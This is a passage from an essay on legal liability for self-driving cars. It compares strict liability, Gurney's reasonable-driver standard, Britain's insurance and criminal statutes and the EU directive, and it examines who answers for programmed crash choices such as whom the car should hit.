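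Strict liability would help the pedestrian on the dark road, since nobody would need to decide what the car ought to have seen. It is harder to apply to a collision between two moving vehicles. Both were necessary for the crash, so a court needs some way to decide which one caused it, and the natural way is to compare how they were driven. It would be hard to defend making Google pay for the accidents that, on Gurney's figures, other drivers had caused. Even the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers who represent injured people, did not call for strict liability right away. In *Driven to Safety* (2017), it said that courts could adapt existing law for now and that strict liability might one day be best.

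Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victim, who may be the person sitting in the car, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. In an ordinary British road accident, the injured person has to prove that a driver was negligent, as Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan (2019) explain in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, but the Act removes that burden in these cases.

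The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. It owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was caused solely by that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time. A policy can exclude an owner who knowingly fails to install safety-critical updates. Any expensive argument about software takes place between two companies after the victim has been paid. Victims still have to show that the car caused the accident, so the Act does not avoid Vladeck's difficulty with collisions.

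| Rule | Who pays the victim | What the victim must prove, besides the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, risk-utility test | Manufacturer | A reasonable alternative design existed, the car was not reasonably safe without it, and the flaw caused the harm |
| Gurney's reasonable driver standard | Manufacturer | The car, in autonomous mode, drove worse than a reasonable driver, and this caused the harm |
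| Widen and Koopman's computer driver | Manufacturer | The computer took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would, and this caused the harm |
| Vladeck's strict liability | Manufacturer | The driverless car caused the harm |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The car's insurer, which can then claim against the manufacturer | The insured car was driving itself and caused the accident |

The British rule is probably the best of these for the victim of a minor crash, because it requires no proof of bad driving and the defendant is an insurer that handles such claims every day. Gurney's standard has the advantage that American courts already know how to judge driving, and it could also be used to decide whether the manufacturer must later reimburse the insurer.

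### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has kept product liability and made it easier to use. Its new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Software now counts as a product, so the company that wrote the driving system can be liable even if another company built the car. Liability is also no longer limited to defects the car had when it was sold. A manufacturer that still controls the software is liable for a faulty update and for failing to supply an update the car needed to stay safe.

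The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

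The driver of the hatchback would surely argue that running a red light is an obvious malfunction. If the court agreed, she could rely on what the car did at the junction, much as Gurney wants, and the manufacturer would have to explain its software. The owner of the scraped van might get nothing, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover property they use exclusively for work.

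## Choosing whom to hit, and who answers for the choice

Under the rules discussed so far, a court has to decide whether the car drove badly. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney turns to crashes the car can no longer avoid. A programmer will have decided months earlier how the car's crash-optimization algorithm chooses what to hit. Gurney analyzes six dilemmas adapted from other writers, first ethically and then legally.

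Ethical theory gives Gurney little help in deciding whom a car should hit. A car that chooses the option with the least total harm can always reach an answer, but some of the answers are ugly. American agencies at the time valued a human life at between $6.1 million and $9.1 million, while a Boeing 787 sold for about $116 million on average. A ten percent chance of destroying the plane therefore counts as $11.6 million of expected harm, and the car would kill a person to avoid it. A car that followed Kant's principle that people have a dignity that objects lack would never make that trade. But the principle gives no answer when the car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, so Gurney concludes that it could not be the car's only rule.

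### Hitting the cheaper car

In the Car Problem, an autonomous car's brakes fail as it approaches a stoplight, and it has to hit one of two cars crossing in front of it. One is a 2015 Mercedes E-Class, which cost at least $52,650 new, and the other is a Toyota Camry of about the same size, which cost $22,970. If the collision would wreck either car but leave its driver unhurt, and the manufacturer has to pay for the damage, the manufacturer saves $29,680 by programming its car to steer into the Camry. Gurney infers that manufacturers may program their cars to "protect" the rich. The gap is wider when the cheaper car is used, as in his original version of the problem, which pairs the Mercedes with a 2011 Jeep Liberty that a dealer would have sold for around $11,584.

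The cars' prices determine the choice only because nobody is hurt in this version. If hitting the Camry would also cause $50,000 more in injuries than hitting the Mercedes, hitting the Mercedes would cost less. But compensation for injuries can also favour the rich, because it includes lost earnings, and a surgeon who misses a year of work loses more than a cleaner does.

The Motorcycle Problem has a similar result. The car must hit one of two riders, and only one is wearing a helmet. Helmets reduce the risk of death by at least 22 percent and the risk of brain injury by at least 41 percent, so the rider with the helmet will probably have the smaller claim. A manufacturer that wants to pay as little as possible would program its car to hit the more careful rider.

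### When doing nothing is cheaper

In Gurney's version of the Trolley Problem, a person driving the car manually is about to run over five pedestrians. The car's safety system can take control and swerve, but the car would then kill one pedestrian who was not in danger. The driver is responsible for five deaths if the system does nothing, but the manufacturer may be responsible for one if the system takes over.

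The difference comes from an old rule that people generally have no legal duty to rescue a stranger. The rule matters even when swerving would kill nobody. If the car could save the five by hitting a parked car, the manufacturer would probably have to pay for the damage, but it might owe nothing for five deaths it failed to prevent. A speaker interviewed by Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2015) likewise said that the liability system punishes harmful acts more severely than failures to act.

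Doing nothing also carries legal risk. Suppose the driver has fainted, and the car detects that nobody has touched the steering wheel for more than five seconds. Gurney points out that the families of the five could call the car's failure to take over a design defect. He thinks they would probably win if the car could have stopped without killing anyone else. This argument should get stronger as automatic braking spreads, because the families can point to other cars that would have stopped. It is weakest in the Trolley Problem, where they would have to argue that a reasonable design kills a bystander.

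### Suing over a deliberate choice

A motorcyclist hit because she wore a helmet might well argue that the car targeted her, and sue for battery, the intentional tort of harmful contact. In law, a person intends a harm if they want it or are substantially certain that it will happen. Somebody who bombs an office to kill one person, knowing that a second person is there, therefore also intends to harm the second.

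The manufacturer surely does not want anyone hurt, but it may be certain that its rule will eventually injure someone. Gurney argues that this certainty is too vague to count as intent. The *Restatement* limits substantial certainty to a particular victim, or a small group of possible victims in a limited area, and the programmer does not know who will get hurt, when or where. A baseball player knows that he will hit a foul ball into the stands during the season, and nobody thinks he commits battery when it strikes a fan. The comparison fits the helmet rule less well, because the rule singles out a type of victim and the player does not. Still, helmeted riders across a country are not a small group in a limited area.

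A negligence claim may fail because many courts forgive a driver who makes a poor choice in a sudden emergency he did not cause. Gurney thinks this doctrine could also protect an autonomous car's choice. That seems generous because, as the philosopher Patrick Lin says in a passage Gurney quotes, the programmer is under no real time pressure.

Gurney would rarely allow punitive damages, which exist to punish and deter outrageous conduct. Philosophers have argued for millennia about choices like whom to hit, and he does not want juries to punish a company for taking a side they disagree with. His exception is the Shopping Cart Problem, in which a car with failed brakes can hit either a loaded shopping cart or a baby carriage. He thinks a manufacturer would deserve punishment if it programmed the car to hit the carriage because that would do less damage to the bumper. If the car hit the carriage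 because of a bug, he would allow only ordinary damages.

### Three ways to avoid choosing

Society could avoid these decisions by banning autonomous vehicles, but Gurney thinks a ban would be indefensible because the vehicles are expected to save lives. Vaccines also kill a few people, and nobody proposes to ban ordinary cars, which kill far more.

Lawmakers could instead require the operator to watch the road and make the decision. This would prevent many disabled people from using the cars and defeat the purpose of a car that lets people read or sleep. Gurney also doubts that it would work. People already look at their phones in cars that need their full attention, and an operator who looked up at the last second would have no time to weigh one life against another. An anxious operator might cause a crash by grabbing the wheel just as the car was about to avoid one.

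The third possibility is to let the software choose at random. Riders would then have no reason to go without a helmet, though Gurney thinks few would do that anyway. He objects that sooner or later the car would hit the baby carriage instead of the shopping cart. That is a good reason not to choose at random among all the options, but a programmer could rule out the carriage first and use chance only between the two motorcyclists. Kant's principle gives no answer there, and adding up the harm penalizes the careful rider for wearing a helmet. Gurney also mentions rule utilitarianism, which looks for the general rule with the best effects. It would spare the rider with the helmet, because such a rule encourages people to wear one.

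Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar, thinks the dilemmas get too much attention. He used one himself in 2012 to argue that engineers should not assume there is always a single right choice. By 2015, in *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley* (Smith, 2015), he was worried about the opposite mistake. In "The Trolley and the Pinto" (2017), quoted in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019), he complains that engineers are expected to resolve "every conceivable ethical quandary" before anyone can use an automated system. He would instead give the car weighted general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. Smith accepts that these rules will sometimes fail, because waiting for perfect ones would delay the larger benefits.

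Smith's approach handles the Car Problem fairly well, because the car brakes and tries to miss both vehicles without considering what either one costs. Gurney admits that a real car would almost never face the certain outcomes his examples assume. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give staying in the lane relative to avoiding humans, and that is a small version of the decision Smith wants to put aside.

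### Owner, manufacturer or government

The robotics site Robohub polled its readers on the Tunnel Problem, in which a child trips in front of a narrow tunnel and the car can kill either the child or its own occupant. Sixty-four percent would have the car kill the child. On who should make the decision, 44 percent chose the operator, 33 percent the government and only 12 percent the manufacturer. Robohub's readers don't represent the general public, so the poll is weak evidence of what most people want.

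The argument for letting the owner choose relies on an analogy to medicine, where patients decide whether to accept a dangerous treatment. Gurney replies that a patient's choice has no direct effect on other patients, while a car owner's choice could kill a stranger's baby. Owners might not even benefit from choosing, because an owner who picked the setting could no longer blame the manufacturer for it and might have to pay damages when the car followed it.

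The manufacturer understands the technology and will often have to pay for the crash, but it also has to sell cars. Gurney imagines a company whose cars would sacrifice their occupants and a rival that advertises "ACME will kill your family". Survey evidence supports him. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the abstract of a 2016 study in which participants in six online surveys approved of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more people. But in the dilemma that Furey and Hill (2020) describe in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, buyers want cars that put passengers first.

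Gurney therefore wants the government to set general rules in what he calls a "Safety Protocol". Manufacturers would know what the law required, and the public would have had a say through elected officials. The rules could forbid a car to choose a victim by race, sex, religion or any other arbitrary ground. They could also rank death as worse than injury, and injury as worse than property damage. Where the rules didn't settle the choice, the car would multiply each possible harm by its probability and take the option with the lowest total.

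Gurney shows why the ranking is not enough by itself. Suppose one option has a 90 percent chance of doing $400,000 of damage to property, and the other has a 0.00001 percent chance of severely injuring someone. A car that always put people before property would accept an expected loss of $360,000 to avoid a one in ten million risk of injury. Even if the injury were a death, valued at $9.1 million, the expected harm from the second option would be 91 cents. The calculation has to override the ranking at some point, but Gurney does not say where and leaves the exact programming to others.

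Germany has since adopted something close to his protocol. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. Earlier ethics guidelines, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, go further and ask manufacturers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. That is a sensible aim, but no design can prevent every dilemma, because children will sometimes run into the road. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair insist that the public has to decide whom the cars save.

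### How the law affects moral judgment

A government that wanted to follow public opinion would have to know what people think, but the law itself may change their views. Huang tested this in a survey experiment about a driverless car whose AI pilot is called Charlie. A tree falls into the road, and Charlie swerves towards two cyclists. Charlie can either seriously injure both cyclists or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure the car's passenger.

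Huang randomly gave each participant one of three accounts of the law. In one, the car had to protect its passengers first. In another, it had to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers. In the third, the law didn't specify what the car had to do. After a reading check, participants learned that Charlie had chosen the ditch, then said whether this choice was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

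More people called the sacrifice morally required when they believed the law required the car to minimise casualties, and more called it prohibited when they believed the law prioritised passengers. The story was otherwise identical and the assignment was random, so the account of the law probably caused the difference. Huang acknowledges that the reading check asked about the law, so some participants may have guessed the researcher's interest and answered accordingly. An earlier experiment by Huang also found that the law can influence moral judgments about a person who could divert a runaway train.

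The result supports Gurney's hope that a protocol would make the cars' decisions seem more legitimate. It also means that a government could not treat later approval as proof that it had chosen well. Huang describes a possible feedback loop in which a law changes people's moral views, and those views then increase support for the law. Participants weren't asked to buy the car, so the experiment can't show that a protocol would overcome passengers' reluctance to ride in it.

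### Immunity and the manufacturer's incentives

In Gurney's final framework, liability depends on what caused the emergency. If the car's own technology caused it, through a bug or a malfunction, the manufacturer pays for the harm. If someone else caused it, the manufacturer is immune unless the algorithm's choice was egregious. Courts would use the car's data recorder to determine the cause. Nevada and California already required autonomous cars to store sensor data from the thirty seconds before a collision.

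In the Trolley Problem, the manufacturer would therefore owe nothing for taking control, and the human driver's insurance would pay for the bystander's death. In the Tunnel Problem, Gurney blames the child, so the manufacturer would be immune whichever way the car went. In the Bridge Problem, a drowsy driver lets a full school bus drift into the car's lane, and the car drives off the bridge to save the children. The occupant's family could sue the bus driver but not the manufacturer.

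This removes the legal penalty for saving people, but it may not give the manufacturer a reason to save them. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, argues that companies will program their cars to minimise what they have to pay, whatever philosophers recommend. In his example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road. The car can hit them, or swerve and overturn with its passenger inside. Suppose each injured person would have a claim worth $1 million (an invented figure).

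| Rule | Cost of hitting the five | Cost of swerving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $1 million | Swerve |
| The teenagers' negligence defeats their claims | $0 | $1 million | Hit the five |
| Gurney's immunity | $0 | $0 | Neither |

The first two rows follow Casey's reasoning. The moral facts are the same in both, but the most profitable choice changes with the law. The third row applies Gurney's proposal to the same crash. Because the teenagers caused the emergency, the manufacturer pays nothing either way and can do what its customers prefer, which is probably to protect the passenger. Gurney suggests that complying with the Safety Protocol could earn a manufacturer some immunity. If immunity required compliance, a manufacturer that ignored the protocol would risk having to pay, and saving the five could become cheaper.

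The framework also leaves the Car Problem unsolved. Because the brakes failed in that case, the manufacturer has no immunity and still saves money by hitting the Camry. Gurney thinks liability gives the company a good reason to minimise damage in such cases, but the same incentive led him to worry about protecting the rich. Only a protocol rule against considering a car's price would solve this, and he does not list one, unless price counts as an "arbitrary ground".

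One of Casey's own examples suggests that his prediction is a little too narrow. In October 2016, a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's cars would save their occupants even if that meant killing pedestrians. After several days of bad publicity, and without any court ordering it to pay anything, the company said that he had been misquoted and that it aimed to protect all road users. Casey accepts that publicity affects profits, but he thinks this makes a company's calculations more complicated without making them more ethical. The remedy for lawmakers is much the same, since they can change the cost of a bad choice more easily than they can make a company more ethical.

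### Who could face prosecution

A crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a forbidden act, although many traffic offences, such as speeding, require only the act. In "Driving into the Unknown", Gurney argued that punishing an operator for what the car did in autonomous mode serves few, if any, of the purposes of punishment. An operator who was reading did not choose to speed, and a fine would not make the software slow down. He would still punish operators who cause a violation by modifying the car, or who know it is malfunctioning and do not take back control.

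Gurney would give the manufacturer complete criminal immunity. If a malfunction breaks a traffic law, he expects the injured person to sue. If the car deliberately crosses a line to avoid a child, he notes that a human driver who did the same could plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater evil. But necessity does not excuse intentional killing. In *Dudley and Stephens* (1884), an English court convicted two starving sailors of murder for killing a third man in their lifeboat, even though all of them would otherwise have died. A prosecutor could try to apply that rule to the Trolley Problem. Gurney gives a mostly practical answer, that nobody can imprison a company and that the manager who told the car to minimise harm meant well and knew nothing of the eventual victim.

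That answer justifies much less than complete immunity. It doesn't justify protecting a manager who knows that the software misses pedestrians at night and hides the test results. Relying on lawsuits also leaves a gap when a car runs a red light and hits nobody, because there is no victim to bring a suit.

Westbrook (2017), in *The Google Made Me Do It*, divides responsibility almost the other way round. The operator would remain responsible for minor traffic violations, which in Michigan carry a fine of up to $100 plus costs, and for more serious offences that require no guilty mind. For the more serious offences, the operator could try to recover the cost from the manufacturer. The manufacturer might be criminally liable for negligent homicide, depending on the facts. Holding the operator responsible gives the police an obvious person to ticket, but it is hard to defend when the car has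 no steering wheel and the operator had no way to obey the law.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 matches Gurney's view of the operator. It protects the "user-in-charge", the person who sits at the controls while an authorised car drives itself, from prosecution for the way the car drives. The user remains responsible for things like insurance. The Act is stricter than Gurney with companies. Regulators can fine the company responsible for the car's self-driving system or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A manager could therefore be prosecuted for hiding the test results, but probably not for making an honest choice between two victims.

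The British protection ends if the car prompts the user to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. Widen and Koopman's work on handovers in civil cases suggests that this moment is difficult for criminal law too, because a person can be blamed for a crash that the computer had already made almost unavoidable. Gurney's exception is narrower, covering only operators who know that the car is malfunctioning. It would spare someone who wakes to an alarm and does not understand it, but also someone who heard a clear prompt to take over and kept watching a film, as long as the car was working properly when it gave the prompt.
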